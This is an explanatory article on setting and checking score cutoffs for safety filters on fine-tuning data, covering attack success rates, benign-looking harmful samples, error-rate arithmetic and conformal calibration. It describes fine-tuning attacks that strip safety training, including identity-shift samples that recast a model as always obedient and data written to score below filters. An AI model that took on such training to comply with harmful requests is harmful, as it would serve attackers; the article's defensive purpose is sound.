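# How to set and check cutoffs when filtering fine-tuning data for safety

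## Scores, cutoffs and the errors a filter can make

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually so that the model does one job well or writes in one style. Each example, or training sample, pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten samples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Public fine-tuning collections can contain nearly a million.

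The model has normally already had safety training, in which its developer teaches it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, malware and the like. Fine-tuning can undo that training cheaply. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) put the cost of one such attack through OpenAI's service at $0.20. The brief also reported that ten openly harmful samples were enough to override many of the guardrails in both models tested, including on topics the samples didn't cover.

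Developers screen fine-tuning data before training on it. A scoring method gives each sample a risk score, which is higher the more likely the sample is to make the trained model less safe. The developer picks a cutoff, or threshold, and flags every sample that scores at or above it. Someone then removes or reviews each flagged sample. There is no settled view on where the cutoff should be or what could justify it.

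Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a commercial filter. Before training starts, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the customer's data. If it finds any above a preset severity level, the whole job fails and the customer gets a list of the offending categories. Customers cannot change the levels, and Microsoft gives neither the numbers nor the reasoning behind them. After training, a second check tests the model itself in simulated conversations. OpenAI has also screened customers' files, but it announced in May 2026 that it would restrict self-serve fine-tuning, and its remaining active customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Anyone who trains an openly available model on data they did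 not write themselves faces the same screening problem.

### Harm in the text and harm in the effect

A sample is harmful if it lowers the safety of the model trained on it, whether or not its text looks harmful. All other samples are clean. This definition is useful because a developer who filters for safety cares about what the trained model will do, and how a sample looks does not reliably predict this.

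The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm often occur separately. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on ordinary public datasets can weaken a model's safety. Stanford HAI also described samples written to make a model more obliging, which moderation tools did not flag; 10 to 100 of them were enough to jailbreak it. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson asked which samples in ordinary data do the damage. They took Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers, and used keyword matching to remove anything malicious. They then picked the 100 remaining samples that most resembled known harmful ones, judged by the model's internal workings rather than the wording. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on those 100 samples alone and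 tested it with 520 harmful requests.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing. The model's ASR was 0% before fine-tuning, 13% after training on 100 random Alpaca samples, and 71% after training on the 100 selected ones. Training on 100 openly harmful samples gave an ASR of 65.8%, so the innocent-looking data did at least as much damage.

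Most of the selected samples were lists, bullet points, arithmetic or unit conversions. To test whether the format itself was responsible, He and colleagues took random samples and rewrote the responses as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. ASR rose from 13% to 55.5%. A reviewer looking for dangerous content would have had no reason to flag any of those samples. He and colleagues conjecture that safety training mostly governs the first few words of a response, and that data full of answers that open with "1." pulls the model away from opening with "I'm sorry".

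The size of the effect depends a good deal on the data and the model. On Dolly, the better of the two selection methods reached 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Alpaca samples picked using Llama-2-7B-Chat gave an ASR of 57%, compared with 26% for random samples. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 49% and 34%. Whether a sample is harmful depends on the model being trained, so a label that holds for one model is only a decent guess for another.

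Later work confirmed the main finding without a reference set. He and colleagues had compared samples against a set of harmful ones, so their result might have depended on which harmful samples they chose. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, instead looked for outliers, samples that would on their own push the model's parameters unusually far, and corrected for that measure's tendency to pick very short answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 3.47 after training on 100 outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 after 100 from Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random samples. They also replicated the earlier result by rerunning the method of He and colleagues, which gave 3.52 and 3.40. The outliers damaged models from other families as well.

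Fine-tuning on only 100 hand-picked samples is unusual, though, so a filter would rarely be used on such a dataset. In a more realistic test, Guan and colleagues mixed about 20 of their outliers into 2,000 Dolly samples, a rate of 1%. The trained model was still significantly more harmful than one trained only on random samples.

A sample's text can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary samples mixed with 100 suspect ones. ASR was 16% when the suspect samples were openly toxic conversations and 75% when they were "identity-shift" samples, which contain nothing toxic but recast the model as an assistant that always obeys. The two results are not directly comparable, because the identity-shift runs used more passes over the data and three times the learning rate. Openly harmful text can also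 have a large effect, since a third dataset, of harmful questions with direct answers, took ASR to 98%.

### Three kinds of score

A *content classifier* scores the text. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard are common choices, and a general language model with a grading rubric can do the same job. These scores take little compute, and a human can check them by reading the sample. Their weakness follows from the points above. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) all give it as a reason for building a different method. Content classifiers can still help, though. Hu and colleagues found that moderation scores completely failed to separate identity-shift samples from ordinary data, yet in their own experiments a filter using the Moderation API reduced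 ASR from 75% to 29%, which is still far too high for a model to be released.

A *representation score* measures how closely a sample resembles known harmful samples inside the model. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of that text. He and colleagues took the final representation at the last token of each response and computed its cosine similarity to those of known harmful samples. This needs only one pass of the sample through the model. However, a sample can resemble a harmful one without having the same effect in training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score ranked the data backwards, so any cutoff would have removed the safer samples and kept the worse ones. Fine-tuning on the 100 samples that looked most harmful gave an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 that looked least harmful.

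A *gradient-based influence score* goes after the effect directly. The gradient of the model's loss on a sample shows how training on that sample would change the parameters. Write $\ell(z)$ for the loss on sample $z$, a measure of how badly the model predicts its response. After one small training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on some other sample $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\eta \,\langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(z') \rangle .$$

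Now let $z'$ be a harmful request together with a compliant answer. If the product is large and positive, training on $z$ makes the model more likely to give that answer, even if $z$ itself is harmless. He and colleagues found that they also had to subtract the same product for refusals. Without the subtraction, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca samples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest-ranked (ASR of 53.1% and 46.6%). With it, ASR was 3.8% for the lowest-ranked samples and 66.5% for the highest-ranked, so the higher-ranked samples did more damage, as they should under a risk score. Hu and colleagues' score also compares gradients, but it uses a measure of the model's tendency to refuse instead of the reference samples.

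Influence scores come closest to the definition of harm by effect, but they are approximations, typically taken at the start of training, and they don't always transfer to new settings. When Li and colleagues tried the gradient score of He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, it picked samples that did less damage than random ones. Computing gradients also took a lot of compute until recently. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced this by computing them for only the last four blocks of a small model, and scored all 939,343 samples of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the top-scoring 20% and trained on the rest. For a small Qwen model, ASR under an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request fell from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst left it at 47.3%.

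That is good evidence for scoring by effect, but much weaker evidence for the choice of cutoff. Reddy and colleagues use their score only to rank samples, so a given value does not correspond to any particular chance of harm, and the score gives no reason to choose 20% over 5% or 40%. They discarded almost 188,000 samples with no labels to show how many of them were clean.

### Counting the errors

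Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 100 are harmful. The share of harmful samples in a dataset is called the *base rate*. Here it is 1%, the same as in the dilution experiment of Guan and colleagues. Suppose also that the scores of clean and harmful samples each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for clean samples and 3 for harmful ones.

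A cutoff of 2.33 flags 99 of the 9,900 clean samples, because only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. It also flags 75 of the 100 harmful samples, because it is 0.67 standard deviations below their mean.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 75 (true positives) | 25 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| **Clean** | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
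| **Total** | 174 | 9,826 | 10,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of clean samples that the filter flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful samples that it does not flag, here 25 out of 100, or 25%. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, is the expected share of flags that fall on clean samples. It is defined as an expectation because the share varies by chance from one dataset to another. In this dataset, the share is 99 out of 174, or 57%.

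So a filter with a false positive rate of 1% is wrong in more than half of its flags. There is no contradiction, because the two figures have different denominators. One divides the 99 mistakes by all the clean samples, and there are a great many of those. The other divides the same 99 by the flags. With base rate $\pi$, false positive rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$,

$$\text{FDR} \approx \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,(1-\beta)} .$$

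With the same scores and cutoff, a larger share of flags is wrong when the base rate of harmful samples is lower. If 10% of the samples are harmful, about 11% of flags are wrong, but if 0.1% are harmful, about 93% are wrong. A developer who has just received a dataset generally doesn't know which case applies.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it from 2.33 to 3 reduces the number of flagged clean samples to about 13 and the FDR to 21%, but the filter then misses half of the harmful samples. Whether that is an improvement depends on how 50 harmful samples among nearly 10,000 would affect the model, which error rates don't measure.

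It can be hard to tell which cell of the table a real sample belongs in. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although the company's own moderation model had flagged none of the entries at a very strict threshold of 0.001. The rejection may have been a false positive, or it may have been a correct flag on data with harmless text but a harmful effect, and the customer had no way to find out which.

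The example is invented and idealised, mostly in ways that favour the filter. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and real datasets don't come with labels showing which samples are truly harmful. The example also separates harmful and clean scores generously. Its AUC, a standard measure of separation that gives the probability that a random harmful sample outscores a random clean one, is 98%. Reddy and colleagues tested their gradient score on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave well outside programming, against closely matched secure code. The AUC was 86.5% for one model and 60.4% for another. Closely matched pairs are a hard test, but if the harmful scores in the example moved down until the AUC was 86.5%, the same cutoff would catch 22 harmful samples instead of 75, and 82% of the flags would be wrong. For comparison, the auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial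 fine-tuning* (2025) caught 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, though it judges whole jobs rather than single samples.

There are roughly five views on how to choose the cutoff. One is to find it by experiment: filter, train, test the model, and move the cutoff until the result is both safe and useful. Another is to guarantee a limit on the false positive rate or the miss rate, which conformal calibration can do by comparing new scores with those of samples whose status is known. People who worry more about the 57% than about the 1% would limit the FDR instead. A decision theorist would estimate how likely each sample is to be harmful, and remove it when keeping it has the higher expected loss. Some researchers would stop relying on cutoffs for single samples. Much of the disagreement is over how much wrongly removing samples harms the trained model, how anyone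 can check the flags when no true labels exist, and how well a cutoff works once somebody writes harmful data to score below it.

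## Choosing the cutoff by training and testing the model

Developers filter fine-tuning data to get a model that refuses harmful requests and still does its job, and error rates matter only as far as they affect that. This is the main argument for training a model at each of several cutoffs and keeping the cutoff whose model tests best. In the example of 10,000 samples, a cutoff of 2.33 leaves 25 harmful samples among 9,826. The developer has to train a model on those samples and test it to find out whether 25 is too many.

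The argument is stronger when harm is defined by effect, because labels are then only guesses about what a training run would show. For example, in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, 30% of which were labeled "harmful". When they removed exactly those pairs, 32.0% of the trained model's answers were harmful. With their own filter, SAFT, which scores pairs without using the labels, the figure was 29.6%. The gap is small, and SAFT may have removed more data. Still, ranking the two filters by agreement with the labels would have favored the one that did slightly worse.

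### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

The two fullest demonstrations of this approach filter pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language and facts, rather than fine-tuning data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, in which a team at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used a small language model, trained as a classifier, to score every document for harmfulness, and removed the documents that scored above a cutoff. They then pretrained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and topped up the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of documents. A difference between the two models therefore can't come from one of them having had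 less data.

Repeating this at several cutoffs gave a curve of usefulness against knowledge about weapons. The developer can pick the point with the most acceptable trade-off. Chen and colleagues picked a cutoff of 0.939, which lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. The filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, code, maths, general knowledge or natural science. Filtering too aggressively did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology, which are closest to the material the team wanted to remove.

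The cutoff of 0.939 is meaningful only for the classifier whose scores it was set on. It is justified solely by the test results of the model trained on data filtered at that cutoff.

The same experiments show that scores on labelled data can be a very poor guide to how well a filter works. The team had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate harmless answers to ordinary science questions, and a version of it trained only to be helpful to generate harmful answers to weapons-related ones. They then compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful documents caught, and has a maximum of 1. Sonnet itself, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96, and the small trained classifier scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team had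 the small classifier scan everything and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models trained on data filtered in these two steps had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may capture a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet never filtered the corpus alone. But a developer who had only the F1 scores would probably have added the second step and ended up with a useless filter.

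### Deep Ignorance

The other demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (O’Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. They measured their success with questions about related but harmless "proxy" knowledge.

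The filter has up to two stages. The first picks out any document that contains at least two keywords from a list of 6,178. It catches 98% of proxy documents, but on a test set that included ordinary web text, only 44% of the documents it picked out were proxy documents. This is unsurprising because the list includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In the second stage, ModernBERT, a small text classifier, scores the documents picked out by the first stage and clears those below a cutoff.

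O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leaned towards removing too much because they worried more about misses than false positives. Their strong filter uses only the keywords, and it removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in the annealing phase, a final stretch of training on higher-quality text. Their weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier for annealing, which cut removals there to 4.96%.

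| | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, no options shown | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| **Strong filter** | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| **Weak filter** | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Chance is 25% on both proxy tests, so the filtered models were roughly guessing when no options were shown. Averaged over the two tests, the strong filter beat the weak one by only half a point, although it removed almost twice as many annealing documents. On these figures, most of the extra removals brought no benefit.

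The general benchmark results are harder to interpret. The model seems to do better with the weak filter than with no filter, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The average across the other three benchmarks is 59.0% with no filter, 58.3% with the strong filter and 59.2% with the weak one. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores almost five points higher on LAMBADA than it does in this comparison, so I would not read much into a difference of a few points on that test.

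O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's cutoff at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing data, but they didn't use these experiments to choose it. They kept further tuning to a minimum to avoid overfitting. The classifier's score is nominally a probability, so this cutoff removes a document if the score for any part of it reaches just over 1%. They also trained a model with a cutoff of 0.5 throughout, which removed only 2.02% of annealing documents and 0.94% of pretraining documents, but they left it out of their main comparisons. Their results are therefore good evidence about whole filter designs but provide little evidence about whether 0.0105 is better than 0.1.

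### From pretraining to fine-tuning

These results may not carry over to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works well for keeping knowledge out of a model, because precise facts come from a small part of the training data, but much less well for reducing a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. They retested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text. The main purpose of a fine-tuning filter is to limit willingness, since even data without dangerous facts can do harm, as the lists and unit conversions that damaged Llama-2 did.

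However, testing a cutoff by training a model takes far less computation in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a compute contract worth $476,000, and each full run took about 15,600 GPU-hours. Training one model took over 100 times as much computation as building and applying the most expensive version of the filter. By contrast, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 112,000 samples in 16 hours on four workstation GPUs. A developer could repeat a run of that size several times. Hu and colleagues automate the search by moving the cutoff until the trained model meets both a safety and a usefulness target.

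For larger jobs, testing the cutoffs on a small model and using the best one on the large model saves compute, but the result may not carry over. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that minor changes to the small model's training settings can alter which version of the data performs best. The best cutoff may also depend on model size. In pretraining experiments reported in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), strict filtering worked better as models grew, because a large model can learn the wanted material from what little of it remains. If that pattern holds, a cutoff chosen on a small model would be too lenient for a large one.

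### Removing a fixed share

Most published fine-tuning filters rank the samples by risk score and remove a fixed number or share from the top, which takes much less compute than training and testing the model to choose a cutoff. The usual share is 20%.

The figure comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained a ranking model to put safe samples first and kept the top 80%. Their dataset combined 90,000 ordinary samples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, which made up just under 20% of the total, so removing 20% was about right. Safety stayed close to the original model's when they kept anywhere from 20% to 80% of the data. For a dataset with no unsafe samples added, they removed only 10%.

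Li and colleagues adopted the 20% rule for their method, LARF, and applied it to ordinary datasets of code, medical questions and maths. LARF first looks for the layer of the model that matters most for refusals, by slightly strengthening or weakening each layer and counting how many more or fewer requests the model refuses. At that layer it computes two average representations, $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ for harmful requests with compliant answers and $r_{\text{safe}}$ for the same requests with refusals. A sample with representation $r$ gets the score

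$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}),$$

and LARF removes the 2,000 highest-scoring samples out of 10,000. For Llama-3-8B trained on code, this gave an ASR of 22%, compared with 28% after removing 2,000 samples at random. For the same model trained on maths, the figures were 18% and 18.75%. Performance on the tasks themselves hardly changed. So the same rule helped somewhat in one case and did almost nothing in the other, at least on the one test set of harmful requests that they used.

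Zhang and colleagues also followed the earlier work and removed the top 20% of 10,000 samples. Their method, DataShield, finds the direction inside the model that separates complying with harmful requests from refusing them. A sample's score measures how much further its response lies in the complying direction than the model's own response would. To save computation, they approximate the position of the model's own response from the end of the prompt. The table gives ASR on the same set of harmful requests that Li and colleagues used, but with a different judge.

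| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF, top 20% removed | DataShield, top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3, Alpaca** | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| **Llama-3, Dolly** | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| **Llama-3.1, Alpaca** | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| **Llama-3.1, Dolly** | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| **Qwen2.5, Alpaca** | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

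(The table omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly, because two rows of the paper's results for that pair are identical to rows for Llama-3, which looks like a copying error.)

Removing 20% of the samples from Alpaca almost restored Llama-3's original safety, but after the same cut to Dolly, the model still complied with 60% of harmful requests. The ranking was probably not the main problem, because training Llama-3 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly samples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, compared with 37% for 1,000 random ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only the 20% cutoff. A stricter one might have made the model much safer, though perhaps less useful.

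The example of 10,000 samples shows why a fixed share is bound to have this problem. The bell curves for clean and harmful scores stay the same, and the filter removes the top 2,000 samples every time. Only the number of harmful samples changes.

| Harmful samples in the dataset | Harmful samples removed | Harmful samples left | Clean samples removed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
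| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,990 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 1,902 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 964 | 36 | 1,036 | 52% |
| 3,000 | 1,967 | 1,033 | 33 | 2% |

With 100 harmful samples, the rule is safe but wasteful, since it removes 19 clean samples for every harmful one. With 3,000, it leaves 1,033 harmful samples in the data, and even a perfect scorer would leave 1,000 because the rule can't remove more than 2,000. The scorer is equally good in every row, so a cutoff of 2.33 would have a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 25% in each, and would remove more samples when more were harmful.

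A cutoff that removes a fixed share of the data would remove the same samples even if every score in a new dataset came out a point higher, whereas a fixed score cutoff would flag far more of them. A fixed share also needs no labels. Removing 20% may be a reasonable precaution for a developer with plenty of spare data and good reason to think that few samples are harmful, but that figure reflects how much the developer is willing to remove, not an estimate of how much of the data is harmful.

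In SAFT (2024), Choi and colleagues scored each sample by how far its representation lies along the main directions of variation in the dataset, on the theory that harmful samples sit far from the centre. They then set the cutoff using 100 labelled samples held out from training. On a dataset that was 25% harmful, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 39.9% to 28.8%, while removing the same number of samples at random gave 37.9%. A labelled set of this size works when harmful samples are common, as they were in these datasets, which were 10% to 30% harmful. At a base rate of 1%, a random set of 100 samples would contain one harmful sample on average and none at all 37% of the time, which gives little basis for setting a cutoff. Hu and colleagues add that a cutoff fixed on held-out data may not suit the next customer's dataset, whose contents the provider can't know in advance.

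### Problems with relying on the test

Training and testing the model avoids most of the problems with fixed shares, because a developer who saw an ASR of 60% would lower the cutoff and try again. Repeated training is expensive, but that is probably not the method's worst problem.

Testing a cutoff first requires a fair comparison, because training on less data can protect a model's safety by itself. Shen and colleagues measured safety by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a model trained on all the data. Keeping the best 80% of samples by their ranking raised this measure by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on the model used for ranking, while keeping a random 80% raised it by 5.0. But keeping the best 20% raised it by 14.5 or 14.2 points, and keeping a random 20% raised it by 15.2. The ranking added nothing to safety at that cutoff, but without the random run the filter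 would have looked successful. Chen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by topping up the filtered data to its original size.

Choosing the cutoff with the best test result can also overfit to the safety test. Suppose that ten cutoffs are equally good, and that the measured ASR varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what Choi and colleagues saw for their harmfulness measure. If the errors are independent and normal, the best-looking cutoff will appear about 2.3 points safer than it really is, which is tolerable. But He and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 17 points when they fine-tuned on small selections from Dolly, and with that much noise the best-looking cutoff would appear about 26 points too safe. A developer can reduce the problem by training several models per cutoff, which multiplies the amount of training, and by keeping a second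 safety test that is not used to choose the cutoff. Chen and colleagues report the results for 0.939 on the same evaluations that they used to draw the curve, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than a third.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the standard set of proxy questions about bioweapons. Three language models all got 405 of the questions right from the answer options alone. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those and 43% on the rest. Tuning a cutoff on the full set would partly favor filters that make a model worse at guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues built a version without the 405 questions and another that hides the options. Chen and colleagues drew their weapons questions from the same family of tests. Safety tests for fine-tuned models have to cover even more,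 since a model can become unsafe in ways that no list of harmful requests includes.

Even a perfect test only shows that one model, trained on one dataset, was safe. It doesn't give the filter's error rate on the next dataset. Suppose a developer has found by experiment that a cutoff of 2.33 works well, but the next dataset has more answers written as lists, which raises the scores of its clean samples by one point on average. The filter will now flag about 900 of 9,900 clean samples instead of 99. The trained model may well still pass its safety test, because removing clean samples seldom makes a model less safe, and the loss of usefulness may be too small to notice. The developer would find the extra mistakes, about 800 of them, only by having someone audit the flagged samples. A provider that screens thousands of customers' files can repeat the search for each customer, but it still couldn't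 tell any of them how often the filter removes clean data.

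## Guaranteeing a maximum rate of false alarms or misses with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives a provider a limit on how often the filter will flag clean samples in data nobody has looked at yet, which repeated training and testing can't provide. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. The calibration works with any scorer, whatever the shape of the score distributions, but it requires a set of samples whose status is known, and the new samples have to resemble them.

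### Ranking a new sample among clean ones

In the most common version, split conformal calibration, the developer first builds the scorer and then leaves it unchanged. They collect $n$ clean samples that played no part in building it, called the calibration set, and score them. When a new sample arrives with score $s$, they count how many calibration scores are at least as high and compute its conformal p-value:

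$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

They flag the sample if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the highest false positive rate they are willing to accept.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration samples and $\alpha$ is 1%. If nine of them score at least as high as the new sample, then $p$ is 10/1,001, which is just under 1%, and the filter flags it. If ten do, $p$ is 11/1,001 and the filter lets it through. So the cutoff is the tenth-highest calibration score, and the filter flags any sample that scores above it.

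To see why this limits false positives, suppose that the new sample is clean and exchangeable with the calibration samples, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 samples is equally likely. The new sample's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The filter flags the sample only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false positive is 10/1,001. For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the probability is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down to a whole number and divided by $n+1$, which is never more than $\alpha$. Ties can only lower this probability, because the formula gives a tied sample the least suspicious rank in its group.

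The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for content classifiers, representation scores and gradient scores. It also holds for a scorer that assigns random scores, which would flag 1% of clean samples and 1% of harmful ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how many harmful samples the filter catches, and it gives no reason to choose 1% over 5%.

### Limiting misses instead

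The same argument can limit misses if the developer has $n$ labelled harmful samples. They set the cutoff at the $k$-th smallest harmful score and flag everything at or above it. The filter then misses a new harmful sample only if its score ranks among the lowest $k$ of the $n+1$ harmful scores, which happens with probability $k/(n+1)$ if the sample is exchangeable with the labelled ones. Since $k$ is at least 1, limiting the miss rate to 5% requires at least 19 labelled harmful samples.

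In the example of 10,000 samples, limiting the miss rate to 5% puts the cutoff near 1.36. The filter then flags 95 of the 100 harmful samples along with 868 clean ones, so 90% of its flags are wrong. The cutoff of 2.33, which keeps the false positive rate to 1%, misses 25 harmful samples, so no single cutoff meets both limits. A developer could use both cutoffs, removing samples above 2.33, keeping those below 1.36, and having people review the 789 in between. Of those 789, 20 are harmful.

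Nineteen harmful samples are enough for the guarantee but far too few for a stable cutoff, because the lowest of 19 scores varies a lot from one set of samples to another. In the example, the lowest score would fall between 0.22 and 1.95 about 90% of the time. A cutoff of 0.22 would flag about 4,100 clean samples, while a cutoff of 1.95 would flag about 260.

Finding suitable harmful samples is probably the harder problem. Labels may not carry over from one model to another, and the guarantee assumes that new harmful samples resemble those used for calibration. For example, a moderation-score cutoff calibrated on openly toxic conversations would presumably let most identity-shift samples through. Someone can also break this assumption by writing harmful data to score low.

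Clean samples are much easier to get than harmful ones, and a few harmful samples mislabeled as clean do not push the false positive rate over its limit. If 1% of the calibration set is actually harmful, the cutoff in the example rises from 2.33 to about 2.67. The filter then flags 37 clean samples instead of 99, which is well within the limit, but it catches only 63 harmful ones instead of 75.

### The guarantee is an average

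The 1% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one developer has a single calibration set, and the samples it happens to contain affect every dataset they filter with it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) states that if scores have a continuous distribution and the samples are independent draws from the same source, the realised false positive rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

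With 1,000 calibration samples and a 1% limit, the actual false-alarm rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times in ten, which means wrongly flagging 54 to 155 of the 9,900 clean samples in the example. About 46% of developers would exceed the 1% limit. With 10,000 calibration samples, the range narrows to between 0.84% and 1.17%.

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by using a stricter cutoff. If they fix $\alpha$ before looking at any scores, they can use the Beta distribution to find a cutoff whose realised rate stays below 1% for, say, 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, for 90% of calibration sets, the limits hold at every cutoff at once, which lets the developer look at the scores before choosing one. With 1,000 calibration samples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The table shows what the developer gives up for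 each guarantee in the example, for a limit of 1%.

| Guarantee | Cutoff among the 1,000 calibration scores | Clean samples flagged, on average | Harmful samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average over calibration sets** | 10th highest | 99 | 75 |
| **90% of calibration sets, $\alpha$ fixed in advance** | 6th highest | 59 | 69 |
| **90% of calibration sets, every cutoff at once** | 4th highest | 40 | 64 |

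A provider that will use one cutoff for months may reasonably accept missing six more harmful samples in a hundred to get the guarantee in the middle row. The stronger guarantees require independent draws from one distribution. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the calibration scores might not converge to their true distribution however many there are.

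### Losses other than a simple error

So far each sample has been either right or wrong. A developer may care about something more graded, such as the share of a customer's file that the filter wrongly removes, or misses weighted by the damage they do. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum $B$ and never rises as the setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. The developer computes the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ on each of $n$ calibration items and picks the least cautious $\lambda$ for which

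$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The expected loss on a new item is then at most $\alpha$. The $B$ stands in for the new item's unknown loss. If the developer knew that loss, they could choose $\lambda$ so that the average over all $n+1$ items was at most $\alpha$, and exchangeability would make the new item's expected loss equal to that average. Assuming the worst possible loss can only make $\lambda$ more cautious, and a more cautious $\lambda$ never raises the loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to the ranking method above.

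A provider could treat each customer's file as one item and define the loss as the share of the file's clean samples that the filter flags. With 1,000 labelled files and a limit of 1%, it would choose the lowest cutoff at which the average share is no more than 0.901%. Treating files as the items is more realistic than pooling their samples, because samples from one customer tend to resemble each other, so a thousand samples from ten customers provide fairly little evidence about an eleventh customer.

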